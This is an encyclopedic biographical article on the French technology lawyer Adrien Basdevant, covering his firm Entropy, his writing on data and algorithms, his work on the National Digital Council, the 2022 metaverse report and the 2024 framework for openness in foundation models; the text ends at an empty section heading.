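# Adrien Basdevant, Paris technology lawyer and adviser on French digital policy

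## Education, law firms, teaching and writing

Adrien Basdevant is a French lawyer and member of the Paris Bar who works on data protection, artificial intelligence and the regulation of online platforms. He is a founder of Entropy, a small technology law firm in Paris. Outside his practice, he sat on the National Digital Council (Conseil national du numérique, CNNum), the independent body that advised the French government on digital questions until 2025. He co-wrote a report on the metaverse for three ministers in 2022, and he is first author of a 2024 paper on what "open" should mean for AI models. Entropy says on its press page, *MEDIA*, that it lodged a complaint against the social network X together with eight civil society organisations.

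Most public information about Basdevant's career comes from him or his firm. Official documents, legal directories and his former firm confirm parts of it and fill one sizeable gap, the years before 2019.

### Education and first firm

Basdevant took the preparatory class at Lycée Henri-IV in Paris, an intensive course for the entrance exams of France's elite graduate schools. He went on to a Master of Science in Management at ESSEC Business School. ESSEC Alumni's *Adrien Basdevant (E12): 'The Future of Metaverses is Still Unknown'* (2022) places him in the class of 2012. He studied law alongside business, took a master's degree in multimedia and computer law, and passed the French bar exam.

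It is less clear which university awarded his law degree. In the text of his profile on the website of his firm, Entropy (*Adrien Basdevant*), he calls himself a graduate of Panthéon-Sorbonne, but the list of degrees on the same page gives Panthéon-Assas, a separate university. The list is probably more reliable because it ties Assas to a named degree, though he may have studied at both.

Basdevant became interested in digital law as a student, when he found *The Future of Ideas* by Lawrence Lessig, a professor of constitutional law at Harvard, in a library. He told the story to the French business magazine *Décideurs*, in a profile that the firm Entropy translated as *Adrien Basdevant, digital trailblazing* (2024). Lessig is best known for the phrase "code is law", meaning that the way programmers build a system determines what its users can do, much as a statute would, but without a vote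 in parliament. Lessig also gave him the model of a scholar who tries to change policy, and Basdevant began to imagine bringing digital rights cases for individuals. In *The Digital "Coup Data"*, Basdevant (2020) takes up Lessig's question of whether the legal code or the computer code governs.

Entropy's account of Basdevant's practice begins in 2019, but by then he had been a partner at another Paris firm, Lysias Partners, for at least two years. Jean-Pierre Mignard, a member of the Paris Bar since 1974, founded Lysias Partners. The firm's *The office* lists fields ranging from white-collar crime and international litigation to digital and media law. Its *Jean-Pierre Mignard* describes Mignard's practice in criminal defence and press law, with several African states among his clients.

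The earliest clear record of Basdevant at Lysias Partners is the firm's *Big Data, Big Business*, which introduces him as a partner who moderated a workshop at the Paris meeting of the Licensing Executives Society, an association of intellectual property professionals. His panel included a product director from the advertising company Criteo and the head of a health technology start-up. They discussed who owns data and how a business can make money from it without violating individual rights. Lysias dates the meeting to April 2016 in one line and calls it "LESI 2017" in another. The later year must be right, since the notes on the speakers cite Criteo's results for the last quarter of 2016.

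### Basdevant Avocats and Entropy

Basdevant left to found his own firm, Basdevant Avocats, in 2019. The Entropy name came later, although some directories date it to 2019. In his profile, he presents Entropy as an extension of the old firm and mentions it after an award from 2023. *Décideurs* already called him the founder of Entropy in a portrait that the firm posted in March 2024. The change therefore happened in 2023 or very early 2024.

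Two companies, Basdevant Avocats and Prométhée Legal, formed Entropy. The firm's *Legal notice* describes it as an association of lawyers with individual professional liability (in French an AARPI), in which lawyers practise under a common name while each answers for his or her own professional mistakes. The notice lists Jocelyn Pitet and Adrien Basdevant as joint owners and publishers of the site, so Prométhée Legal is presumably Pitet's side of the association. Basdevant Avocats still exists inside Entropy, which explains why some directories list Basdevant under the older name. In 2026 Entropy said it had six lawyers and one legal officer.

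Firms like Entropy spend much of their time advising companies on what they may do with data. For example, Entropy reports in its *expertises* that it obtained permission from the CNIL, France's data protection authority, for a European start-up to process emergency calls with machine learning to detect the risk of cardiac arrest. A start-up that wanted to train such a model on recordings of past calls would have to answer questions under two European laws.

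The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, governs nearly every use of information about an identifiable person. The start-up needs a legal ground for using the recordings. Somebody calling an ambulance is in no position to consider a consent form, so the company will need a ground other than consent. The calls also reveal people's health, and the GDPR forbids the processing of health data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The company must also work out whether its engineers can remove names and addresses before training, how long it may keep the audio, who informs the callers, and what happens when a caller asks it to erase a recording already used to train the model. Because the data is so sensitive, the company needs to complete a written impact assessment before processing it. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to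 decisions with serious effects that a machine makes alone. It doesn't apply to a system that only alerts a human operator, provided the operator really does decide.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI products based on the dangers they pose. It bans a few practices, sets heavy duties for "high-risk" systems and sets lighter transparency duties for certain others, such as chatbots and deepfake generators. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models (often called foundation models), which are large models that developers train on broad data and others adapt to many uses. Most AI systems fall outside these groups and face no specific requirements under the Act. The Act lists software that evaluates and classifies emergency calls as high-risk. Our start-up would therefore have to manage risks throughout the system's life, check and document its training data, keep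 logs, build in human oversight and show that the product conforms before selling it. If it built on another company's general-purpose model, it could ask that company for technical documentation.

These duties take effect in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the duties for makers of new general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the 2024 text, the rules for most high-risk systems, including this one, were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses on the list. A lawyer advising the start-up has to begin with the current timetable, because the dates in the 2024 text are no longer reliable.

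Other assignments on the firm's list relate more directly to policy. Entropy reports advising a major generative AI company on developing its foundation model, and a "major AI player" on its public policy strategy during regulatory negotiations. It offers to help clients influence public authorities and to write their contributions to consultations. It also supports non-governmental organisations in digital rights litigation. *Adrien Basdevant*, his ai-PULSE conference biography, also mentions both AI companies and rights cases. Many lawyers act for both companies and campaigners, and this is not improper. But the firm does not name these clients, as expected given a lawyer's duty of secrecy, so outsiders cannot tell which of them had a stake in a question on which Basdevant has taken a public position.

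Legal directories began listing him fairly recently. Chambers ranks him as "Up and Coming" in data protection in France. He already had that rank in the 2025 guide (*Ranking tables*), and Chambers' *Firm Profile* for 2026 shows him as Entropy's only ranked lawyer. Legal 500's *Entropy* names him as practice head in a one-sentence comment. Best Lawyers has listed him among its "Ones to Watch" since 2026 for information technology law and for privacy and data security law (*Adrien Basdevant*). Such rankings measure reputation among clients and fellow lawyers (Best Lawyers surveys peers), which has some value, but they don't test the quality of his advice or his results in court.

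### Teaching and Coup Data

Basdevant teaches in a master's programme that ESSEC runs with the engineering school CentraleSupélec. Entropy calls his course technology regulation and data ethics, while *Adrien Basdevant*, his contributor biography at the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, gives the title as "Data Ethics & Cyberspace Regulation". The press kit that the Conseil national du numérique (2021) issued when he joined it is more specific, listing the protection of personal data, artificial intelligence and cybercrime. Entropy also lists him as a speaker on blockchain and digital public affairs at Sciences Po, the Paris university for political science, which suggests guest sessions more than a regular post. The press kit also lists a seat on the scientific committee for digital humanism at the Collège des Bernardins, a cultural and research centre in Paris, and a talk on AI and Covid-19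 at the Council of Europe in April 2020.

He also created an online magazine, Coup Data. In the 2020 essay that introduces it, he says it aims to promote a European view of digital technology, recommend public policy, answer entrepreneurs' practical questions and defend individual freedoms. It publishes short interviews with specialists ("3 Questions To...") and pieces that look at the world through data ("Kaleidoscope"). The name, a pun on *coup d'État*, comes from a book.

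### *L'Empire des données*

Basdevant and Mignard published *L'Empire des données* ("The Empire of Data") in March 2018, when both were partners at Lysias. According to the publisher's blurb, reproduced by the bookshop Readzis, the book offers a history of data collection and some ways to protect individuals and society. They restated the core of its argument in a banking law journal that September, and Basdevant went over it again in a later interview.

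In *Big Data et intelligence artificielle*, Basdevant and Mignard (2018) begin with the state. Governments have long counted people and goods to tax, raise armies and deal with famine and epidemics, and statistics developed alongside the modern state. Statisticians worked with samples and averages and deliberately neglected unusual cases. In their account, big data analysts keep the outliers too and, instead of testing a hypothesis, let the machine draw a general rule from correlations. That rule then helps to decide which individuals get a loan, a job or a university place, and on what terms.

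Their examples come mostly from consumer credit. One American card company cut some customers' credit limits because other people who used the same shops had repaid badly. Another, CompuCredit, settled with the US Federal Trade Commission over a scoring system that took account of purchases such as marriage counselling. They also take a finding from the American law professor Frank Pasquale: in a study of 500,000 files, 29 per cent of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between credit bureaus. Gaps that large are hard to explain if the bureaus are all measuring creditworthiness, and a borrower with the lower score may pay tens of thousands of dollars more over the life of a loan.

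Basdevant and Mignard accept that some algorithms, such as those used for credit, have to treat people differently, but they ask that the criteria be objective and socially acceptable and that the people affected be able to contest them. French law went some way towards this for the public sector after a scandal in 2016 over the opaque system that assigned school-leavers to universities. The administration must now tell people when it has used an algorithm to take a decision about them, and explain the algorithm's main features on request. Explanations are harder to get from private companies. Basdevant and Mignard read recital 63 of the GDPR as denying access whenever a trade secret protects the algorithm. That overstates the restriction, because the same recital adds that such concerns should not lead a company to refuse all information. Their practical complaint that a right to know the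 logic of a private algorithm is of limited use still holds.

The article's account of big data is inconsistent. The authors write that big data takes everything into account, but later warn that the data are often incomplete, wrong or out of date. The second claim is sounder, and their case about discrimination depends on it, because they stress that gaps and errors in the original data lead to unequal treatment. A lender that knew everything about everyone might still be unfair, but not for that reason.

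The magazine's title is a pun on the danger it describes, and Basdevant's use of the term has changed over time. In the 2018 article, a "coup data" is the act of giving data a dominant place without being able to control how others collect, analyse and use them. In *Data Empire*, an interview about the book, Basdevant (2020) goes much further and speaks of the overthrow of the rule of law in favour of government by algorithm, though he says only that this could happen if algorithms that nobody can understand or challenge came to govern us. In the December 2020 essay, he writes that "we are experiencing" a seizure of power by those who process data. He worries there about pre-emption, as when a bank refuses a customer it predicts will pay badly, a stadium turns away someone a system marks as dangerous, or a defendant with a 93 per cent predicted chance of reoffending has trouble claiming the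 presumption of innocence. The 2018 version is easy to accept and leads directly to rules on transparency and audit. The later version needs evidence that courts and governments are in fact ceding power, but he offers mostly hypothetical cases.

The interviewer, Louis Armengaud Wurmser of ESSEC's alumni association, asked Basdevant how an algorithm was fundamentally different, since people who decide on loans also follow set criteria and people are biased. Basdevant conceded that the human brain may be the ultimate black box. In partial answer, he said that we can recognise the motives behind a human decision and see that they are open to challenge, whereas we usually don't know how the algorithm works.

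A bank can hide its motives as well as its software. An auditor can also run an algorithm twice on the same file with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a loan officer. Basdevant and Mignard's proposal for audits by a panel of independent experts relies on this advantage.

The French jurist Barraud, in *Le coup de data permanent*, also argues that the algorithms of the large platforms set rules of conduct outside the state. But he points out that people often influence the algorithms too, as when a shop bases its recommendations on what its customers have already bought. He still thinks that algorithms have more power over people than people have over them. Basdevant's description of citizens as administered by algorithms leaves little room for people's influence on the algorithms.

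Basdevant's remedies are more cautious than his rhetoric might suggest. He rejects the popular idea that people should own and sell their data, because ownership implies exclusive control. If he owned the data point "Adrien", nobody else could use the name. Data also gain most of their value when combined with other data, and individuals cannot price their genetic code or taste in music, so most people would sell for almost nothing. He prefers the French approach, in which people hold rights over their data as part of their person. He wants programmers to learn ethics, judges to learn statistics, and more organisations like None of Your Business, which the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems founded to bring data protection cases. He does not oppose innovation itself, and he compares those who oppose it out of fear to the Luddites.

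Basdevant told ESSEC Alumni that he began by writing about these subjects and then pursued them on the CNNum. Mignard joined the council with him when it renewed its membership in February 2021.

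## The National Digital Council and the 2022 metaverse report

In February 2021, Basdevant and Mignard joined the National Digital Council, whose advice did not bind the government. France had created the council in 2011, under President Nicolas Sarkozy, and by 2021 its official task had broadened to examining how people relate to digital technology and offering ideas to the public and decision-makers. According to the Conseil national du numérique's *Bilan & perspectives d'une année de mandature* (2021), the Prime Minister appointed sixteen members and the presidents of the Senate and the National Assembly chose four parliamentarians, all for two years. Members were unpaid and met in full session at least once a month.

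The renewed council's co-chairs were Gilles Babinet, an entrepreneur who had been the council's first president, and Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles, who ran the bank Crédit du Nord. Other members included a psychiatrist, a logician and several economists. The council's press kit for the renewal included a short statement from each new member. Basdevant wrote that technological choices must not escape democratic debate, a concern he had taken from Lessig, and that he wanted to promote a European vision.

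### What the council published

In its first year the council produced five dossiers, on knowledge, false information, democracy, digital money and the attention economy. Basdevant and Rahaf Harfoush led the dossier on false information (Conseil national du numérique, 2022), which came out in June 2021. Harfoush, a digital anthropologist, had worked on Barack Obama's 2008 campaign.

The dossier follows a false story from the people who invent it to those who believe it and pass it on, and looks for the weak points in institutions and technology that let it spread. Its contributors wanted platforms to release data from past elections so that others could study earlier manipulation. They also wanted more openness about the algorithms that rank information, and controls that let users adjust what a platform recommends. A companion note dealt with QAnon, the American conspiracy movement, and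 the coming French elections.

Basdevant had called for transparent algorithms since 2018, so the recommendations fit his earlier work. But by 2021 many people in Brussels were asking for the same thing, so the resemblance doesn't show who drafted what. Leading a dossier meant steering several months of work with the help of the council's staff, so his role is good evidence that he shaped the result, but not that he wrote it.

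His part in *Civilisation numérique* ("Digital Civilisation"), a 120-page book the council published in February 2022, is harder to identify. (The press release is misdated 2021, though it looks back on the council's whole first year.) *Civilisation numérique* describes an internet that began as a dream of free exchange. It argues that powerful companies and states took advantage of that freedom because there were no common rules. It calls for citizens to "politicise" digital technology, meaning to argue about it in public and not leave it to experts. Basdevant lists the book among his publications, as he does the work on false information, but all twenty council members signed this one and the co-chairs led the project.

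### The end of his membership

Basdevant left the council between October 2022, when the culture ministry still presented him as a member, and March 2024, when *Décideurs* called him a former member. He most likely left in February 2023, when his two-year term was due to end. But Babinet and Mercadal-Delasalles stayed on as co-chairs until 2025, so the government may have extended other members' terms too.

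Entropy's team page and his Chambers profile still described him as a member of the council in 2026, although it no longer existed. ActuIA's *The National Council for AI and Digital Technology Takes Over from CNNum* reports that on 12 June 2025 the minister for AI and digital technology, Clara Chappaz, announced its replacement by the Council for AI and Digital Technology (CIAN). The new co-chairs were Anne Bouverot, the government's envoy for its AI summit, and Guillaume Poupard, a former head of France's cybersecurity agency.

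The Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique does not list Basdevant as a member, but it lists only one person from the 2021 council, Senator Patrick Chaize. Babinet was on the AI Commission that the government set up in September 2023, but Basdevant was not. His public appointments therefore concerned digital policy in general and, for a few months in 2022, the metaverse.

### The metaverse mission

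Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 and began to promote the "metaverse", a term from science fiction for shared, immersive virtual environments. Governments worried about missing out on the next internet. According to The Big Whale's *Metavers*, Emmanuel Macron called for a "European metaverse" during the French presidential campaign so that France would not depend on American or Chinese companies.

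On 14 February 2022 the ministers for the economy and culture and the secretary of state for digital affairs commissioned a study of the metaverse from Basdevant, Camille François and Rémi Ronfard. François, a researcher at Columbia University, also co-wrote the 2024 paper on open AI models with Basdevant. Ronfard worked on computer graphics at Inria, the French national research institute for digital science. They finished in July, and the ministers received the report in October, after the election and a change of government.

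This report is better evidence of Basdevant's views than a book with twenty signatures, because it has only three authors. It doesn't list who wrote each chapter. He probably wrote much of the part on regulation, which is closest to his practice, but all three signed the whole report.

The mission was meant to explain the metaverse as much as to make recommendations. Basdevant told ESSEC Alumni, in an interview Entropy also published, that the goal was to clarify a debate prone to confusion. The mission interviewed more than 80 people, among them museum directors, psychologists, virtual reality researchers and the musician Jean-Michel Jarre. Industry was well represented, with three people from Meta, three from Microsoft and four from Ledger, a French company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency. The list of interviewees includes nobody from the CNIL and no digital rights campaigner.

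François, who co-wrote the report, also worked in the industry. The Ministère de la Culture's press release described her as an executive at a leading augmented reality company, while the report introduces her only as a Columbia researcher. Augmented reality, which overlays digital objects on the real world, competes with the headsets that Meta was selling. Her job gave her useful knowledge, but the report should have mentioned it.

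However, *Mission exploratoire sur les métavers* (Basdevant, François and Ronfard, 2022) found that industry was pushing metaverses far harder than the public was asking for them. It even suggested that a metaverse with a few million users and a useful purpose might be better than one that everybody used for the benefit of private interests. The report was more lenient towards French cryptocurrency firms, and its summary includes, with little examination, their complaint that EU rules suited them badly.

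### A definition without headsets or cryptocurrency

The people interviewed for the report disagreed about what a metaverse was. Some defined it as immersion, others as the internet itself. The report's working definition is an online service that gives access to real-time simulations of shared three-dimensional spaces that persist when a user leaves and where people can have immersive experiences together.

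This definition deliberately leaves out much of the marketing. A metaverse can use headsets or an ordinary screen. It can also include avatars (digital figures that represent users) and blockchains (shared ledgers that record who owns a cryptocurrency or a digital collectible), but it requires neither. Many companies at the time presented the metaverse and "Web3", a plan to rebuild the web on blockchains, as a single movement. The report responded that Web3's inventor had not mentioned virtual worlds when he proposed it in 2014.

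The report's figures support the separation. It estimated that Fortnite had around 270 million monthly users and Roblox 150 million. Both are gaming platforms that people can use without a headset or a cryptocurrency wallet. Meta's Horizon Worlds had 200,000 users, and Decentraland, where people bought virtual land with cryptocurrency, had 300,000. Under this definition, the metaverse of 2022 consisted overwhelmingly of video games and had existed at least since Second Life opened in 2003.

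The definition is so broad that very few rules could sensibly apply to everything it covers. Headsets raise concerns about nausea and the recording of eye movements, while blockchain-based worlds raise concerns about theft and tax. The report accepted this limitation and criticized many calls for an "ethical metaverse" for only copying the familiar list of problems with social media.

### Ten proposals

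Macron wanted a European metaverse. Basdevant and his colleagues told the government that this was unrealistic, because it would need too many partners at every technical level and Europe could not supply all the parts. They also advised against looking for a "European Google of the metaverse". Most of their ten proposals pursue the more modest goal of a strong French position in the components and standards that any virtual world would need.

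They therefore asked the state to analyse where the industry's value lay before spending money on it, and to send senior people to the bodies that set technical standards. Those bodies are open to anyone, but countries that stay away have to accept what others decide. They also wanted the state to supply common services, such as open geographic data and a trustworthy way to prove one's identity. They advised against following South Korea in building virtual counters for government services, because nobody in France had asked for them and many people already struggled with the ordinary websites.

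Culture takes up a large part of the report. European museums and theatres had tended to make their ambitious immersive works with American companies, as when the Centre Pompidou worked with Google on Kandinsky. The report recommended using public contracts to bring French cultural institutions and French technology firms together. It proposed a research institute for immersive arts modelled on Ircam, the Paris centre where composers work alongside computer scientists. It also proposed that a consortium under Inria build showpieces for the 2024 Olympics, covering training, tourism and life behind the scenes. Two further proposals were for long-term research on social risks and a way to measure environmental impact.

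The remaining two concern law and policing. One is for the government to start adapting the GDPR and two newer EU laws, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers the duties of online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which covers the market power of the largest ones. The other is to develop French tools to trace offenders and collect tax in virtual worlds. French ministries were paying an American company, Chainalysis, to follow cryptocurrency transactions, and the report pointed out that such a supplier could see in real time what the ministries were searching for. That is a serious objection to relying on Chainalysis, but a French tool would be just as intrusive for the people it traced, and the report says little about limits on its use.

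### Reading emotions

The chapter on regulation begins with the sensors in virtual reality headsets. A headset has to measure the wearer's head and hand movements so that the picture matches them. Newer devices may also record where the wearer looks, how the face moves and how the voice changes. An algorithm could use these signals to guess whether someone is bored, afraid or attracted to a product.

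The GDPR covers guesses about emotions if they relate to an identifiable person. But Article 9, which gives health data extra protection, does not list emotions. A company that inferred depression would probably be handling health data, but one that inferred boredom would need only an ordinary legal ground.

The report discusses adding mental data to the list, as well as an alternative from two French law professors, Judith Rochfeld and Célia Zolynski, who suggested that the law should regulate sensitive *uses* of data. Their approach seems better because the same data can serve very different purposes. A headset may need to track the wearer's eyes to draw a sharp image, and an advertiser may want the same measurements to find out what the wearer desires. A rule about use could stop the advertising without restricting the display, whereas a rule about the type of data would burden both.

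Rochfeld and Zolynski also wanted a ban in principle on systems that recognise and manipulate emotions. The report sets out their case sympathetically, but its formal proposal is timid and asks only that work begin on adapting existing laws. Under a bold heading, the report calls for a new fundamental right to mental integrity, then quotes Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which already guarantees one. A specific rule that a regulator could enforce was still missing.

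The authors warned that people might deploy large numbers of AI-driven avatars to harass others or spread false stories, and that users might be unable to tell them from humans. They published this warning weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it has held up well. They also thought that virtual worlds would probably remain divided by language because real-time speech translation was not an option, but ordinary phones and earphones now offer it.

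### Identity and private justice

A person who harasses someone in a virtual world may be hard to find, but requiring everyone to show a passport would expose personal data that advertisers and thieves could exploit. The 2022 report proposes a digital wallet that holds certified facts about its owner. For example, the state could certify a customer's date of birth in the wallet. The wallet could then prove to an adults-only virtual nightclub that she is over 18 without revealing the date, using what cryptographers call a zero-knowledge proof.

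The report also describes a proposal from the French postal group La Poste and its subsidiary Docaposte for pseudonyms that the authorities could lift with a warrant. Users would be anonymous to one another and to the platform, but not to a court. This is a reasonable compromise for serious crime, but users would still have to trust whoever can link the pseudonym to the person, and a careless or abusive government could misuse that power. La Poste and Docaposte also had a commercial interest in the proposal, since they sell digital identity services.

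The last part of the chapter returns to the theme of *L'Empire des données*, companies that make rules in place of the state. A platform writes its terms of use, decides who has broken them and carries out the punishment, which makes it a judge in its own case. The chapter cites Riot Games, publisher of League of Legends, which posts "rulings" with fines of tens of thousands of euros. Those rulings deal mainly with professional teams and players, who accept a league's discipline much as footballers do, so an ordinary user who loses an account and everything bought with it would have been a better example.

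The report asked whether the law should encourage arbitration independent of the platforms. The DSA, which the EU adopted in the month the report was published, partly provided for this. It requires most platforms to handle complaints about their moderation decisions, and it lets users take disputes to a certified outside body, whose decisions are not binding.

### Reception and aftermath

The culture minister, Rima Abdul Malak, and the digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, both welcomed the report, but neither committed money or adopted a particular proposal in the statements that the Ministère de la Culture published. Abdul Malak said her ministry would draw on the recommendations for a strategy to support creation. Barrot praised the report's practical suggestions and said France must play a leading role.

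The ministry also changed the list of proposals. Its press release gives ten, but it omits the report's proposal on tools for tracing crime and collecting tax. It puts first a call to win back leading positions in global digital services, which is not among the report's ten. This makes the release's opening more triumphant than that of the report, which is cautious. Quoted in the release, Basdevant praises metaverses as spaces of innovation, but he also insists on protecting users and respecting climate goals, public health and what society will accept.

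Journalists emphasised different parts of the report. CoinDesk's *Start Regulating the Metaverse Now, Researchers Tell French Leaders* (2022) focused on regulation, although only one of the ten proposals involves changing the rules. Deguerry (2022), writing in a magazine for the vocational training sector, stressed that French companies were active in every part of the technology but scattered, which is closer to the report's main concern.

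The definition has lasted longer than the excitement about the metaverse. The Académie des technologies (2023) quoted it to explain the term. In July 2024 the CSPLA (2024), which advises the culture ministry on copyright, said it had chosen a cautious definition in the same spirit, rather than the vision of one global network into which much of life would move. However, the CSPLA included avatars in its definition, whereas Basdevant and his co-authors had deliberately treated them as optional.

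EU law has since addressed two of the report's legal concerns. The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and classes most other emotion recognition as high-risk. A games company that wanted to infer players' emotions from their faces would therefore face heavy duties but no general prohibition. This is less than Rochfeld and Zolynski wanted, and the Act did not change the list in Article 9 of the GDPR. A 2024 regulation on digital identity requires every member state to offer a digital wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet must let people prove a single fact, such as their age, without sharing the rest of their data.

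The report deserves little credit for either change, because the European Commission had proposed both laws in 2021, before the mission began, and the report discusses both drafts.

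## The 2024 framework for openness in AI models

In 2024 Basdevant and Camille François worked together on another term that people used in incompatible ways, "open" as applied to AI models. Some companies that called their models "open" or "open source" had published almost everything about them, while others had released only the finished model.

For ordinary software, "open source" has an agreed meaning. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a program a computer can run. The software is open source if anyone may use, study, modify and share that code. A competent programmer who has the code can work out why the software behaves as it does and fix it.

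A foundation model is harder to open up because programmers write only a small part of it. They write code that describes a large network of simple calculations, then train the network on a vast dataset, often taken largely from the web. Training adjusts billions of numbers, the model weights, until the network predicts the data well. Anyone with the weights can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further for a new purpose, but nobody can read the weights the way a programmer reads code.

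*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) reports two views on which part of a model counts as its source code, and does not choose between them. On one view, training resembles compiling, so the data is the source and a company that publishes only weights has published a compiled program. On the other, the weights are the source, because people who want to change a model usually start from them and never touch the original data.

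### The Columbia meeting

The paper came out of a February 2024 meeting held by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics (IGP). More than 40 people from AI companies, non-profit laboratories and civil society took part. A smaller group prepared a background document, and after the discussion the organisers began revising their first diagram of a model's parts, according to Mozilla's *Technical Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI*.

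Basdevant and fifteen colleagues posted the paper on 17 May 2024. He is listed first, with two affiliations, Mozilla and Entropy. The names fall into three groups, each in alphabetical order, and the first group is Basdevant, François and Victor Storchan of Mozilla.ai. These three most likely led the writing, and Basdevant probably comes first because of his surname, although in computer science first place often goes to whoever did most of the work. The contacts for the paper are François and Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla.

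The other authors include Yann LeCun of Meta and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. In July 2023 the Initiative had publicly said that Meta's licence for Llama 2 was not open source. That disagreement may help explain why the paper deliberately sets no requirements for calling a model open. One question it leaves unresolved is whether only licences that the Initiative recognises should count.

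The paper calls its framework descriptive, but it favors openness, which its introduction says "must continue to be defended as a global priority". It lists fifteen possible benefits, from reproducible research to lower procurement costs, and explains what more openness could achieve for each component. It has no matching list of the risks of releasing each component.

### Components, systems and attributes

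The framework starts with the model itself and divides it into datasets, code and weights.

The datasets include the huge collection used for the first round of training and smaller ones for teaching the model particular tasks. Preference datasets record which of several answers people liked better, and developers use them to shape the model's tone and its refusals. Developers use evaluation datasets to test the trained model. Outsiders can learn something different from each kind. For example, a researcher who wants to know why a chatbot refuses certain questions would learn more from the preference data than from the web pages used in the first round of training.

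In the framework, the code includes programs for cleaning the data and for training, fine-tuning, testing and running the model. It also includes the model's architecture, meaning the design of the network. A developer may publish the weights from the end of the first training round, snapshots from earlier in training, versions adapted to a task such as conversation, or compressed versions that run on cheaper machines.

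The framework also covers the system around the model. A company that builds a chatbot adds a user interface, hidden instructions to the model (the system prompt), settings for its output and tools that record how people use it. The system also needs chips, storage, drivers and software libraries. The framework's distinction between a model and a system comes from the AI Act. It matters because a company can build a closed product on an open model, or add safeguards that the model lacks.

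Finally, the framework has three attributes that can apply to any component: documentation, safeguards and licensing. For example, a model's weights are a component, and the licence that governs them is an attribute. People often confuse the two when they argue about "open" models. Anyone could download Llama 2's weights, but the Open Source Initiative objected to the licence. The authors point out that licences written for code may not suit weights well, and they cite research that found no specified licence for more than 70 per cent of popular datasets on two large sharing platforms.

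The framework's one major limitation is that it concentrates on systems whose weights people can at least download, so it is less useful for models that companies provide only through their own websites.

### Why not a score or a scale?

Others had already tried to measure openness. Irene Solaiman, an AI policy researcher, sorted releases into six levels from fully closed to fully open. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands rated chatbots on 13 criteria, and a Stanford group used 100 indicators of transparency. The Open Source Initiative was drafting a definition under which a system would either qualify as open source or fail.

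Each method discards information that the Columbia framework keeps. A model with open data but a restrictive licence is hard to place on a single scale. In an overall score, excellent documentation can make up for missing data. EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, also complained that scores encourage people to treat transparency as a goal in itself, when its purpose is to serve other goals such as accountability. The framework avoids these problems because it is an inventory in which readers check how far the developer has opened each component. Downes, a Canadian education researcher, liked the paper for this reason and contrasted it with the Initiative's single view.

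But governments often need to decide which models deserve a label, and an inventory is not enough for that. The AI Act exempts the makers of some open-source models from part of their paperwork, so regulators have to know which models qualify. The Paris report *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) still calls the definition of open-source AI "unsettled", but recommends that the EU use the Open Source Initiative's definition as a minimum requirement for funding. It also recommends rewarding deeper openness using two other standards, among them the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which, like the Initiative's definition, has thresholds, and which sorts models into three classes.

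Basdevant and his co-authors foresaw this use. In an appendix, they overlay the Linux Foundation's 17 items on their own diagram to show how others could add requirements to their description. In *Exploring openness in AI*, the Open Source Initiative welcomed the paper as a contribution to its own work. It finished its definition in October 2024.

### Two releases compared

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released its OLMo models the same month as the Columbia meeting. According to Basdevant and colleagues, the institute published the weights, the full datasets, the training and evaluation code, the training logs and more than 500 snapshots of the models taken during training. Outsiders can therefore search the data for private information or for questions from the tests used to evaluate the models. Those with enough chips can also change the data and retrain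 a model. Few developers publish this much, though a Swiss consortium released another "fully open" model, Apertus, in September 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Open-source artificial intelligence*.

Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer in August 2026. The DropTimes' *Open-Weight AI Is Reopening an Old Web Question* (2026) describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model for agents that run on the user's own machine, with weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. A company may run the model, fine-tune it and sell the result without asking Meta. But the weights alone don't show what data Meta used or how it filtered that data, and nobody can repeat the training from them.

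OLMo is clearly more open on the inventory, but it isn't the better choice for every purpose. A historian of AI or an auditor would want OLMo, while a small firm that needs a capable assistant on its own computers may prefer Muse Glimmer and have no need for the data.

G7 digital ministers (2026) have since proposed four labels for such differences in a non-binding text. "Open Source AI with Open Data" requires the weights, the code and the full training data, all under an open-source licence. "Open Source AI" lets a developer describe data it cannot legally or technically share. "Open Weights AI" requires the weights and the code to run them, and "Weights Available AI" covers licences that restrict use. OLMo fits the first or second label. Muse Glimmer fits the third if Meta also released the code to run it, and Llama 2 fits the fourth. The first two labels avoid the dispute over whether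 data are source code by giving each side its own term.

### Does safety depend on the system?

The framework also has a political purpose. In 2023, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and elsewhere argued that some highly capable models might be too dangerous to release openly. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once the company publishes the weights, it cannot recall them, and anyone can fine-tune the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

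Basdevant and colleagues reply that nobody can judge safety from the model alone, because safety depends on where and how people use the model. They draw on an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Kapoor also co-wrote the paper). If someone asks a model to write an email telling customers to update their bank details, the model cannot distinguish a bank's request from a fraudster's. An email provider that sees the link and the thousands of recipients has a much better chance of telling them apart.

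They also favour assessing marginal risk, the danger that an open model adds beyond what closed models or older technology already pose. If people can use a search engine to find the same dangerous instructions that a model could give them, withholding the model's weights achieves little.

The first reply is persuasive about accidents and about requests that are harmful only in context. It is weaker against a determined attacker, who can download the weights and run the model without the system safeguards. According to the paper's own appendix, a malicious actor can also cheaply break a released model's safety training. The argument about marginal risk suits this case better, but it requires a new comparison for each more capable model, so it cannot justify open release in general.

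A second Columbia meeting, in November 2024, produced a more careful version of the claim. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) say that safety is at least as much a property of the system as of the model, but add that the safety of the underlying model "remains crucial". Basdevant did not co-write the paper.

### What the authors could not agree on

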